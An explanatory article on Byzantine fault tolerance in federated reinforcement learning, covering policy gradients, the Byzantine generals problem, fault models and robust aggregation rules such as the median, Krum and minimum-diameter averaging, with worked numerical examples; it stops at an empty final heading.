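# Byzantine fault tolerance in federated reinforcement learning

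## What is federated reinforcement learning, and how can one bad agent spoil it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In federated reinforcement learning, many agents each gather their own experience and together improve one shared rule for choosing actions by exchanging numerical summaries instead of the raw experience. This can greatly reduce the trial and error each agent needs, but it also lets every agent influence the result, including any that are broken or controlled by someone who wants the learning to fail. Computer scientists call such agents Byzantine, and Byzantine fault tolerance is the system's ability to keep learning despite them.

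### The learning problem

Suppose a company has ten delivery robots, each in its own warehouse, and all the warehouses have the same floor plan. The usual mathematical description of one robot's task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries), a set of actions (turn left, drive on, put the parcel down), a probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s,a), say 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. Each run starts in a state drawn from a distribution ρ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that each observation reveals the full state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) points out that this is a simplification, since an agent generally observes the world only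 partially. The robot does not know P or R in advance and has to learn about them by driving.

A policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability that the robot picks action a in state s. The symbol θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, for example the weights of a neural network. One run of H steps yields a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the discounted return of that trajectory is

R(τ) = R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … + γ^(H−1) R(s_(H−1),a_(H−1)).

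With γ = 0.9, a delivery at step 3 adds 0.73 to the return and a delivery at step 20 adds only 0.12. Two runs of the same policy rarely match, because wheels slip and the policy chooses actions partly at random. We therefore measure a policy by its expected return J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average return over all the trajectories it could produce.

Some methods learn values first and derive the policy from them. The value function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return of a robot that starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows its policy. A robot that knew Q*(s,a), the values under the best possible policy, could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in every state. Agents can share estimates of Q just as they can share gradients, and the problem with averaging described below affects both.

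### The policy gradient and its noise

The other approach adjusts θ directly. The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction of parameter change that raises expected return fastest, and it has a compact formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ|θ) ],

where p(τ|θ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the policy. This looks useless at first, since p(τ|θ) depends on how the warehouse behaves, which nobody has told the robot. But the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum: one term for the starting state, one for each transition, one for each choice of action. Only the last kind contains θ, so everything about the warehouse drops out of the gradient. What remains is a quantity that the robot can work out from its own run:

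g(τ|θ) = [ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ] × [ R(τ) − b ].

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this estimator, called REINFORCE. The number b is a baseline, a typical return to compare the run with. The update makes a run's actions more probable if its return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. Williams proved that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true gradient.

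A single estimate can still be far off, as Williams's simplest case, a unit with two possible actions, shows. Suppose the robot faces one fork, where it turns left with probability p and earns 1 for left and 0 for right. The expected return is then p, and its gradient with respect to p is exactly 1. Without a baseline, REINFORCE gives 1/p after a left turn and 0 after a right turn. At p = 0.5, the robot computes 2 half the time and 0 half the time, but never the true value of 1. At p = 0.1, it computes 10 on one run in ten and 0 on the other nine. With p = 0.5 and a baseline of b = 0.5, both turns give exactly 1, which removes the noise, but no baseline is that good in a real warehouse.

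Long tasks make matters worse, because a single number, the return, is used to judge every action in the run. *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional Density Estimation* (2013) notes that the variance of REINFORCE estimates can grow in proportion to the length of the trajectory, and that the estimates tend to stay noisy even with a baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of policy gradients, since the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance.

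### One federated round

In its simplest form, which Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, set out, the federation has K agents and one central server that everybody trusts. Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters θ to all K agents.
2. Each agent runs the policy in its own copy of the environment and collects a batch of trajectories.
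3. Agent k averages g(τ|θ) over its batch and sends the server the result, a vector g_k with one entry for each parameter.
4. The server combines the K vectors into one direction and moves θ a small step that way. With plain averaging the update is θ ← θ + η (g₁ + … + g_K)/K, where η is the step size.

The robots don't communicate with one another, and no trajectory leaves its warehouse. Fan and colleagues also assume that every agent faces the same Markov decision process, which is why the ten warehouses share a plan. They list this assumption as a limitation because real agents often differ.

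In other designs, an agent may make several updates of its own and then send its changed parameters instead of a gradient. In federated Q-learning, it sends estimates of action values. The usual way to merge these reports is some form of averaging, known in ordinary federated learning as FedAvg.

### Why agents pool their experience

The first reason is that experience is slow and expensive to collect. Fan and colleagues report that plain policy gradient methods need on the order of 1/ε² trajectories to reach a policy at which the squared length of the gradient is at most ε on average, so a tenfold smaller ε takes a hundred times as many trajectories. The distribution of trajectories also shifts whenever the policy changes, so the agents can't collect their data once and reuse it, as a company can in much of supervised learning. They have to keep returning to the environment, which may be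 slow, expensive or fragile. Sometimes more data can't be bought. A hospital that wants to learn treatment rules, for example, is limited to the records of patients it has admitted.

Several hospitals together have more data than one, but they may not be allowed to share patients' records. For a fleet of vehicles, Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) note in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* that trajectories full of video and sensor readings can also be too large to send. The size of a gradient does not depend on the length of the drive.

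The privacy gained by keeping trajectories local is less certain than papers' introductions tend to suggest. The survey *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), which covers federated training for agents built on language models, warns that attackers can invert gradients to recover training text, and that recent attacks do so exactly and for large batches. An agent still reveals less this way than it would by sharing the trajectories themselves.

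Pooling helps because averaging reduces noise. If K honest agents send independent, unbiased estimates of the true gradient, each with standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√K. Averaging over ten robots cuts the noise to about a third, and averaging over a hundred cuts it to a tenth. To reach a given accuracy, each of K agents therefore needs only about 1/K of the samples that one agent would need alone, which researchers call a linear speed-up. The same scaling holds for action values. Maity and Mitra (2026) write in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* that one agent with T samples of every state-action pair can learn Q* with an error of about 1/√T, whereas K agents with T samples each can reduce the error to about 1/√(KT).

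Experiments support this when no agent is faulty. Fan and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. Performance was clearly better with three federated agents than with one, and it improved again with ten.

### How a plain average fails

All of that rests on honest reports. Suppose that one agent knows what the other K − 1 are going to send, and wants the average to come out at some value v of its own choosing. It need only send

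K v − (the sum of the other reports).

One of K robots can make the server's average equal any value v by sending Kv minus the sum of the other reports. When the server adds up all the reports, the others cancel, and dividing by K leaves v. Suppose nine robots report a gradient of 1 for some parameter, which would raise it. To make the average −1, the tenth sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The server computes (9 − 19)/10 = −1 and lowers the parameter. The same method works on each entry of a vector, so the tenth robot can choose both the direction and the length of the whole update.

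Giving the agents unequal weights does not help. A bad agent whose report has weight w can divide by w instead of multiplying by K as the agent above did, and this works for any nonzero w. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) states the general result for gradient descent, which is that no update rule that forms a linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Adding honest agents does not help either, because the bad agent only has to send a larger number.

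An attacker doesn't need full control to do damage. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) gives a counterexample in which one corrupted value per coordinate turns the average of n reports into −g/n, where g is the true gradient. The resulting step is small but points backwards, and a run of such steps is enough to make a policy worse. In reinforcement learning, the damage also affects later data, because the updated policy collects the next batch of experience. Once one robot has spoiled the shared policy, the nine honest robots use it to collect their next trajectories.

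An agent can also do a lot of harm without knowing anything about the others. Maity and Mitra simulated 1,000 agents in which the corrupted ones added a fixed error of 10,000 to whatever they reported, and the server took the plain average. They found large errors with 1%, 5% and 10% of the agents corrupted. Even at 1%, the ten corrupted agents shift the average by 100, while every true value in the task is at most 2, because rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.5.

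Fan and colleagues measured how faulty agents affect a learned policy. On the half-cheetah task, they made three of ten agents faulty and ran federated versions of two standard policy gradient methods, with no filter against bad reports. In one test the faulty agents sent random vectors. In another they ignored the policy and acted at random, but computed their gradients correctly. In a third they reversed the gradient and enlarged it 2.5 times. Under every fault, both methods did worse with ten agents than with one agent learning alone. Reversed gradients can cancel the honest ones. If every honest agent sent g, the total would be 7g − 7.5g and the average −0.05g, which would push the policy slightly in the wrong direction. Only the random actions, which the experimenters used to simulate hardware failure, stopped both methods from learning at all.

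That last finding matters because most bad reports probably have mundane causes. Fan and colleagues mention failing robot hardware and incorrect clinical records. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, add software bugs, network delays and unrepresentative local data. Jordan and colleagues include messages that arrive in the wrong format or not at all. Some of these faults are mild. If one report in ten is missing and the server reads it as zero, an average that should be 1 becomes 0.9, and the server only takes a shorter step. At the other extreme, an attacker takes over some agents and either corrupts the trajectories they learn from or writes their reports directly, a distinction made in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025). The Byzantine failure model covers all of these faults because it assumes nothing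 about what a faulty agent sends.

The server has very little evidence for deciding which reports to discard, even when one looks wrong, as a report of −19 does among nine reports of 1. It cannot inspect the trajectories behind a suspicious gradient, because federated learning is meant to keep them private, and in the setting of Fan and colleagues it cannot track an agent's past messages either. Honest reports also differ from one another. Maity and Mitra (2026) stress in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* that agents in the same environment visit its states a different number of times by chance alone, so even uncorrupted estimates can look quite different to the server.

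The fork in the warehouse is an extreme case. When the robots turn left only one time in ten and each reports after a single run, a typical round brings nine reports of 0 and one of 10, from the only robot that found the parcel. The average is 1, which is exactly right. If the server discarded the 10 as an outlier, it would be left with nine zeros and would learn nothing.

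## What is a Byzantine failure, and why is it called the strictest fault model?

A Byzantine failure is one in which part of a system may do anything, including falling silent, sending nonsense, or sending whatever false messages do the most harm. The idea comes from research in the late 1970s and early 1980s on aircraft computers, which had to keep working when a processor failed. Federated learning researchers adopted the idea and most of its assumptions, but their problem is different, and so are the limits on how many bad agents a system can tolerate.

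### The Byzantine generals

The engineers of an aircraft control system called SIFT had to keep several clocks synchronised even if one was faulty. As Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993) recount in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, the engineers could ignore a kind of misbehaviour only if they could prove it improbable enough, so they assumed nothing about how a faulty clock behaves. Such a clock can show different times to different processors. If each processor then averages the readings it receives, the processors get different averages, and the working clocks disagree even though only one clock is broken.

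*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) stated the problem in general terms. Each of K processors holds a private value, such as a clock reading, and the processors exchange messages in pairs. Afterward, all the working processors must hold the same list of values, and the list must include each working processor's actual value. Pease and colleagues proved that tolerating one faulty processor takes four processors in total. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough, according to Lamport's later note on the paper.

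Two years later the same three researchers retold the problem as a story. Lamport has written in a note on the second paper that the main reason for publishing it was to give the problem its new name. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine several divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Their generals communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to talk them into a bad one. They could share their opinions and take a majority vote, but that works only if every loyal general receives the same set of opinions. The problem therefore comes down to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others, his lieutenants, under two conditions:

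- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three is a traitor, and the only possible orders are "attack" and "retreat". Lieutenant 1 might find himself in either of these situations:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has now heard "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from his colleague. Because the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack.
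2. The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has again heard "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from his colleague.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages both times, so he has to attack both times. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant must retreat if the commander tells him to, whatever his colleague reports. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 therefore attacks while Lieutenant 2 retreats, and the two loyal generals fail to agree. Pease and colleagues proved that even an unlimited number of message rounds doesn't help, since a traitor can keep his story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and rely on the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof.

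The result extends to larger armies. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor. Since that is impossible, K generals can cope with f traitors only if K ≥ 3f + 1, which means that more than two thirds of them must be loyal.

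Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three values he holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant holds at least two copies of the true order and so obeys it. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they hold the same three values and make the same decision. To tolerate f traitors when f is more than one, the generals have to relay reports of reports over f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, the last round alone can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to deliver one order.

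All of this assumes that a traitor can misreport what somebody else said, which unforgeable signatures prevent. A treacherous Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he can't forge the commander's signature. A treacherous commander can still sign two contradictory orders, but the lieutenants will show them to each other and both follow the same default order. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

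Lamport gives a different figure in his note on the 1980 paper, where he says that 2f + 1 processors are enough with signatures. The two figures probably apply to different tasks. Signatures ensure that everyone receives the same votes, but if the generals then decide by majority, the loyal ones must still outnumber the traitors. A signature proves only who sent a value, so a hacked delivery robot can still sign a false gradient.

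### From the mildest fault to the worst

Researchers often make the problem easier by assuming that components fail in milder ways. Barborak and colleagues arrange the common assumptions in a nested order, in which each fault class includes the milder ones:

| Fault | What the failed agent may do | Example with a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Stop working and alert the others | The robot announces a flat battery and drops out |
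| Crash | Halt or lose its internal state without warning | The robot goes dead in the middle of a round |
| Omission | Also fail to send or take in a message | One report never reaches the server |
| Timing | Also finish a task too early or too late | A gradient arrives after the policy has changed |
| Incorrect computation | Also produce a wrong result, the same for all observers | A bug reverses the sign of every reward |
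| Authenticated Byzantine | Also lie at will and tell different recipients different things, but not alter a signed message undetected | A hacked robot sends −19 where the honest ones send 1 |
| Byzantine | Anything that is possible in the system | A hacked robot also falsifies messages it relays for others |

A guarantee against Byzantine faults means that the result will have a stated property whatever the f Byzantine agents send. They might send an old gradient, a wrongly computed one, or nothing at all, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* handles by having the server read a missing report as a vector of zeros. Because a Byzantine agent could choose to behave like an agent with any milder fault, a method that tolerates Byzantine faults also tolerates all milder ones. The guarantee also covers mixtures of faults, so a system that tolerates three Byzantine robots can handle one with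 a flat battery, one with a bug and one under an attacker's control at the same time.

A method that tolerates crashes does not necessarily tolerate Byzantine failures. Averaging whichever reports arrive handles crashes well, since the mean of nine honest gradients is nearly as good as the mean of ten, but one report of −19 ruins the average.

Fan and colleagues say that researchers regard the Byzantine model as the "most stringent fault formalism". It is stringent in what it requires of the algorithm, which must handle more when there are fewer limits on what a faulty agent can do. Barborak and colleagues instead apply the word to the limits themselves. They call a fault class stricter when it restricts the failed processor more, which makes Byzantine faults the least strict of all.

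Random faults and deliberate attacks get the same guarantee because the proof doesn't depend on why a report is false. The reason can still affect whether the proof's assumptions hold. Lamport and colleagues note that if processors only malfunction at random, a simple arithmetic code is enough for a signature, since a broken processor is very unlikely to produce a valid one by chance. Signatures need real cryptography to withstand an intelligent attacker.

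### What a Byzantine agent can and cannot do

In federated reinforcement learning with a trusted server, the model fits on one line. In each round the server receives from agent k

the gradient estimate g_k if agent k is honest, and any vector whatever if it is Byzantine.

The bad agents are so dangerous because they are assumed to know so much. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that Byzantine machines know all the data in the system, the programs that the workers and the server run, and even the random numbers that the server draws. Knowing the random numbers lets them defeat an obvious defence. Suppose the server averages only five of the ten reports and picks the five at random. The bad agents know which five it will pick, and can send whatever moves the average to where they want it. Work on the generals problem often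 assumed an adversary that knew less. Barborak and colleagues list four standard limits on the adversary, including that it cannot predict random events.

Byzantine agents can also collude. Jordan and colleagues assume a single entity that sees every agent's state and every message and controls all the Byzantine agents. A rule that tolerates one Byzantine agent can fail against two, because one can send an extreme report that makes the other's look central.

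The set of Byzantine agents may also change from round to round. If three of ten robots can be Byzantine at a time, an attacker could take over robots 1 to 3 in the first round, 4 to 6 in the second, and so on, so that after four rounds every robot would have sent false messages at least once. Jordan and colleagues conclude that remembering past messages does not help identify which agents are Byzantine now. A server that used reputation scores would mark down robots that have since recovered and continue to rely on those the attacker takes over next.

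However, Byzantine agents cannot change or delay messages that honest agents send, and the server knows which agent sent each message. In the versions with a central server, nobody can corrupt the server. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the data stored on the machines, although the machines may lie about it. Jordan and colleagues assume that a Byzantine agent can't alter any agent's stored state, even its own, because an agent that is Byzantine in one round may be honest in the next and would then carry the corrupted state forward.

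Two of these limits are hard to meet in practice. Real networks lose messages, and the usual remedy is to count an agent with a bad connection as a faulty agent. A fleet that can tolerate three Byzantine robots can therefore tolerate only one attacker if two other robots have unreliable radio links. The agents must also work in rounds, so that the server can detect a missing report. Barborak and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that, without any synchronisation, processors cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement even if the only fault is one crash.

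### Where the strictest model is not strict

The word "strictest" refers to what a failed agent may do. The model makes a strong assumption about how many agents may fail, because it puts a fixed upper bound on f. Without this bound, an adversary could corrupt every agent, and no guarantee could be proved. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows the bound and suggest estimating it from records of past failures. This is reasonable for worn-out motors, but such records reveal much less about an attacker who has not struck yet.

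Independent faults rarely exceed a sensible bound on their number. Suppose each of ten robots independently has a 5% chance of being faulty. The chance that more than three are faulty is then about one in a thousand. But if all ten run the same software, and an update has a 5% chance of containing a serious bug, the chance that all ten fail together is one in twenty, about fifty times higher. If the bug reverses the sign of every reward, the server receives ten gradients that agree with one another but point the wrong way. Each robot's behaviour still fits the Byzantine model, but too many robots are faulty, so a rule that looks for reports out of line with the majority has no honest majority to compare them with.

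An attacker can also break the bound by posing as many agents, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If anyone may join the federation, one person could add eleven invented robots to the ten real ones, making 11 of the 21 participants Byzantine. Signatures stop an attacker from impersonating an honest robot, but not from registering new ones. Protection has to come from outside the algorithm, for example from checks on who may join. Running different software on different robots is a similar outside measure, which reduces the risk of a shared bug.

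Others criticize the model as too pessimistic. Few real attackers can read every honest agent's data, and broken sensors don't plan attacks. Barborak and colleagues call the all-powerful adversary the safest and most conservative assumption, but they warn that defending against it takes a lot of resources, and that algorithms built only for this case can be limiting and impractical. If a company knew its robots could only fail by crashing, it could average the reports it received and keep learning with as few as one surviving robot.

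Lamport and colleagues accept that tolerating Byzantine failures takes a lot of resources. They argue that a system can use fewer only by assuming how things will fail, and that a system which needs extremely high reliability cannot rely on such assumptions. The SIFT engineers needed that reliability because a wrong guess about a faulty clock could have brought down an aircraft. Chen and colleagues add that a federation of many different devices is too unpredictable for anyone to list its possible faults in advance.

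This answer to the complaint is convincing for a federation of thousands of devices that belong to strangers. It is weaker for ten robots that one company owns, maintains and keeps locked up, because the engineers may well be able to justify planning for fewer kinds of faults.

### Agreeing on a value and estimating a gradient

The loyal generals need to hold the same value, whereas a learning server needs an estimate close to the true gradient ∇J(θ). Solutions to the generals problem do not carry over directly because they rely on majority votes. As Lamport and colleagues point out, voting makes a system reliable only if all working processors produce the same output. Honest robots send different reports because each learns from its own trajectories, so no report has a majority.

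*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* considers two ways to make learning fit the older approach and rejects both. The agents could agree on one sample of data and all compute the same update from it. This would make voting possible, but each agent would have to receive all the data and do all the work, so there would be no benefit to having many agents. Federated learning also forbids sharing the trajectories. Alternatively, the agents could agree on an update that one of them proposes, but they would have no way to check that the proposer had computed it from real data.

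With a trusted server, learning can succeed as long as fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine, whereas the generals can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are traitors. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) and many later papers adopt the one-half condition. Learning's tolerance for small errors does not explain the difference, because Lamport and colleagues found that the one-third limit still applies when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

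The proof turns approximate agreement into exact agreement. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks his colleague and copies his decision, or retreats if the colleague has not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants whose times are within ten minutes of each other cannot make opposite decisions. A method that let three generals agree approximately despite one traitor would therefore let them agree exactly, which is impossible.

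The limit on faulty robots is higher in federated learning because the server is trusted. Each robot sends one report to the server, so it cannot tell different robots different things, and the server broadcasts the same policy to all of them. This removes the hardest part of the generals problem, leaving only the need to limit the influence of false values. Without a trusted server, the robots must also reach agreement among themselves.

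Estimates from a finite amount of data have some error even if every agent is honest, so the useful measure is how much error the Byzantine agents add. In their October 2026 paper on federated Q-learning, Maity and Mitra proved that, for their algorithm, this added error shrinks as each honest agent collects more data and vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) studies exact fault tolerance, in which the honest agents find exactly the optimum they would have found without the faulty ones. This is possible only under a further condition, 2f-redundancy, which means that any K − 2f honest agents together have the same optimum as all the honest agents together. Robots in identical warehouses meet this condition in principle, because they share one objective J(θ). But their estimates of its gradient are noisy, and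 a Byzantine robot can hide a false report within that noise.

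## How can a server combine reports when it does not know which are false?

The server does not have to work out which robots are sending false reports. It only needs an update close to the average of the honest ones, and it can usually get that by replacing the plain average with a calculation that a few extreme values can't pull far. Researchers call such a calculation a robust aggregation rule. Statisticians had studied some of these calculations for decades, but the six rules that most later work builds on entered distributed learning in 2017 and 2018. (FedPG-BR, the method of Fan and colleagues, instead uses a filter designed for policy gradients.)

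Suppose K robots send reports and at most f of the robots are Byzantine. Each report is a list of d numbers, one for each policy parameter.

### Six rules from 2017 and 2018

The simplest approach is to handle each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules of this kind. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the K values it received for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if K is even. If fewer than half of the values are false, the result stays within the range of the honest values.

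To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the values in each coordinate, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining K − 2f. A false value remains after trimming only if f values lie above it and f below. At most f − 1 of the other values are false, so at least one honest value lies on each side of it.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proposes a rule called mean around the median. For each parameter, the server finds the median of the reported values and averages the K − f values closest to it. With ten robots (K = 10), three of them Byzantine (f = 3), this rule averages seven values, while the trimmed mean averages four.

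All three rules require little computation. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the amount as proportional to dK, the same order as a plain average. Their weakness is that they ignore relationships between parameters. Suppose three honest robots report (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The median of every entry is 0, so the server leaves the policy unchanged, although each robot reported a gradient of length 1.

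The other three rules compare whole reports. The geometric median, which Chen and colleagues brought to this problem in 2017, is the point whose total distance to all the reports is smallest. They point out that minimising the total of the squared distances instead would give the plain average. Squaring gives remote reports more influence, whereas with unsquared distances a report of −19 has no more influence than a report of −1. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server has to approximate it step by step, which takes only slightly more computation than dK.

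Krum, also from 2017, picks one report and discards the rest. As *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* describes it, the server does the following:

1. It computes the distance between every pair of reports.
2. For each report, it adds up the squared distances to the K − f − 2 nearest other reports. This sum is the report's score.
3. It uses the report with the lowest score as the update.

Krum scores each report only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, so an extreme report can't make another false report look central. With ten robots, three of them Byzantine, each score covers five neighbours. At most two of a false report's neighbours can also be false, so it can be selected only if it is close to at least three honest reports. Krum requires K > 2f + 2, where K is the number of robots and f is the number that are Byzantine. Its computation grows with K² because it compares every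 pair of reports, which means 45 pairs for ten robots and almost half a million for a thousand.

Minimum-diameter averaging, or MDA, averages the group of K − f reports that agree best. To find this group, the server measures the largest distance between any two members of every possible group of that size and picks the group for which this distance is smallest. Ganesh and colleagues trace the idea to a 1985 statistics paper and its use in distributed learning to 2018. The drawback is that the number of groups grows quickly, from 120 with three Byzantine robots among ten to about 2.3 trillion with fifteen among fifty.

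The server can use only the median and the geometric median without knowing f, the number of Byzantine robots. Ganesh and colleagues note that for the other four rules it can use an upper bound on f, but the guarantee then weakens as if that many robots were Byzantine.

### Ten reports, three of them false

Suppose seven honest robots report 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for some parameter, which average 1.0. In one case, the three Byzantine robots all report −2.5, and in the other they all report 0.7. The table gives the server's result in each case. The Krum results use a common variant that counts one more neighbour, because the original rule ends in a tie.

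| Rule | False reports at −2.5 | False reports at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.05 | 0.91 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean (three cut at each end) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Geometric median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MDA | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Mean around the median | 1.0 | 0.79 |

The reports of −2.5 make the plain average negative, so the server would lower a parameter it should raise. All six robust rules avoid this. MDA recovers the honest average exactly, because any group of seven that includes a −2.5 has a diameter of at least 3.5, whereas the honest group has a diameter of 0.6. The trimmed mean is somewhat low because it also cuts the three highest values, the honest 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

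When the false reports move to 0.7, the median and the trimmed mean do not change, but MDA gets worse. The tightest group of seven is now the four reports at 0.7 plus 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and its average is about 0.79. The plain average is 0.91, which is closer to the truth than the result of any robust rule, so rules that protect against extreme false reports can lose accuracy when the false reports are mild.

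No rule for combining the ten numbers could have identified the false reports, because the numbers would be the same if the robots reporting 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 were the Byzantine ones. In that case, 0.79 would be the right answer.

Mildly false reports can shift MDA's result even when they fall outside the range of the honest ones. If the three false reports are at 0.41, MDA still selects a group that contains them, because it is narrower than the honest group, and returns 0.66. At 0.39, that group becomes wider than the honest one, so MDA selects the honest group and the result returns to 1.0.

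The damage false reports can do is limited by how far apart the honest reports are. If the honest reports are twice as close together, at 0.85, 0.90 and so on up to 1.15, and the false ones again copy the lowest, MDA gives 0.89 and its error falls from 0.21 to 0.11. The server can completely remove obviously false reports, but those that blend in with the honest ones leave an error proportional to the honest reports' spread.

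### A guarantee in terms of the largest honest disagreement

A server that always answered zero, as Yin and colleagues point out, would be immune to Byzantine robots and would learn nothing. A useful guarantee therefore has to say how close the result comes to the honest average. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, introduced the one that Ganesh and colleagues later applied to policy gradients. For f < K/2, a rule F is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for any K reports x₁, …, x_K and any group G of K − f of them,

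‖F(x₁, …, x_K) − x̄_G‖ ≤ λ × (the largest ‖x_i − x_j‖ with i and j in G),

where x̄_G is the average of the group. The definition covers every group of K − f reports because any of them might be the honest one. When G is the honest group, the false reports do not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't loosen the bound by sending larger numbers. If all the honest reports are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the server must return their common value, just as a majority vote would.

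A smaller λ is better. The table shows the values of λ that Ganesh and colleagues list, along with those values calculated for ten robots, three of them Byzantine. Δ is the smaller of √d and 2√(K − f).

| Rule | λ | One parameter | 28 or more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 2f/(K − f) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean | Δ f/(K − f) | 0.43 | 2.27 |
| Mean around the median | 2Δ f/(K − f) | 0.86 | 4.54 |
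| Median | Δ K/(2(K − f)) | 0.71 | 3.78 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (K − f)/√(K(K − 2f)) | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Krum (the variant above) | 1 + √((K − f)/(K − 2f)) | 2.32 | 2.32 |

All the errors in the ten-report example are within the bound, some by a wide margin. The largest distance between honest reports is 0.6, so the trimmed mean's error can be at most 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.26, and it was 0.15 both times. MDA's limit is 0.51, and its error was 0.34 when the false reports were at 0.41. Krum's limit is 1.39, and the larger of its two errors was 0.2.

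No rule can achieve a λ below f/(K − f), which is 3/7 for this fleet. The proof resembles the argument about the three generals. Suppose seven robots report 0 and three report 1. If the three are Byzantine, all the honest robots agree, so the server must output 0. If three of the robots reporting 0 are Byzantine instead, the honest reports are four 0s and three 1s, with an average of 3/7. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must again output 0, which is wrong by 3/7 of the honest spread. For a single parameter, the trimmed mean achieves this limit exactly.

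Rules that work entry by entry lose their advantage when there are many parameters. Each entry of the result can be off by some fraction of the honest spread, and errors in d entries can add up to a vector √d times as long. This factor stops growing at 2√(K − f), because a limited number of reports can't disagree strongly in every entry without also being far apart as whole vectors. A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters or more, so the last column of the table applies, and MDA has by far the best guarantee there.

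These are worst-case figures, and learning tends to go better in practice. Ganesh and colleagues tested all six rules in one policy gradient method with three of ten agents Byzantine. On a pole-balancing task, every rule reached the maximum score of 500 within 1,000 trajectories under each of three kinds of attack. On a harder pendulum task, only MDA reached the top score in every test. This agrees with the table, but two small tasks are weak evidence for a ranking.

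By these formulas, when only one robot in a hundred is Byzantine, λ for MDA falls to 0.02, while for Krum and the geometric median it stays near 2. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that MDA, the trimmed mean and mean around the median all discard suspicious values and then average the rest, which cancels noise. Krum and the two medians find a central point without averaging. A fleet that uses them is well protected but loses much of the noise reduction that was the reason to federate.

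### A guarantee in terms of the average honest disagreement

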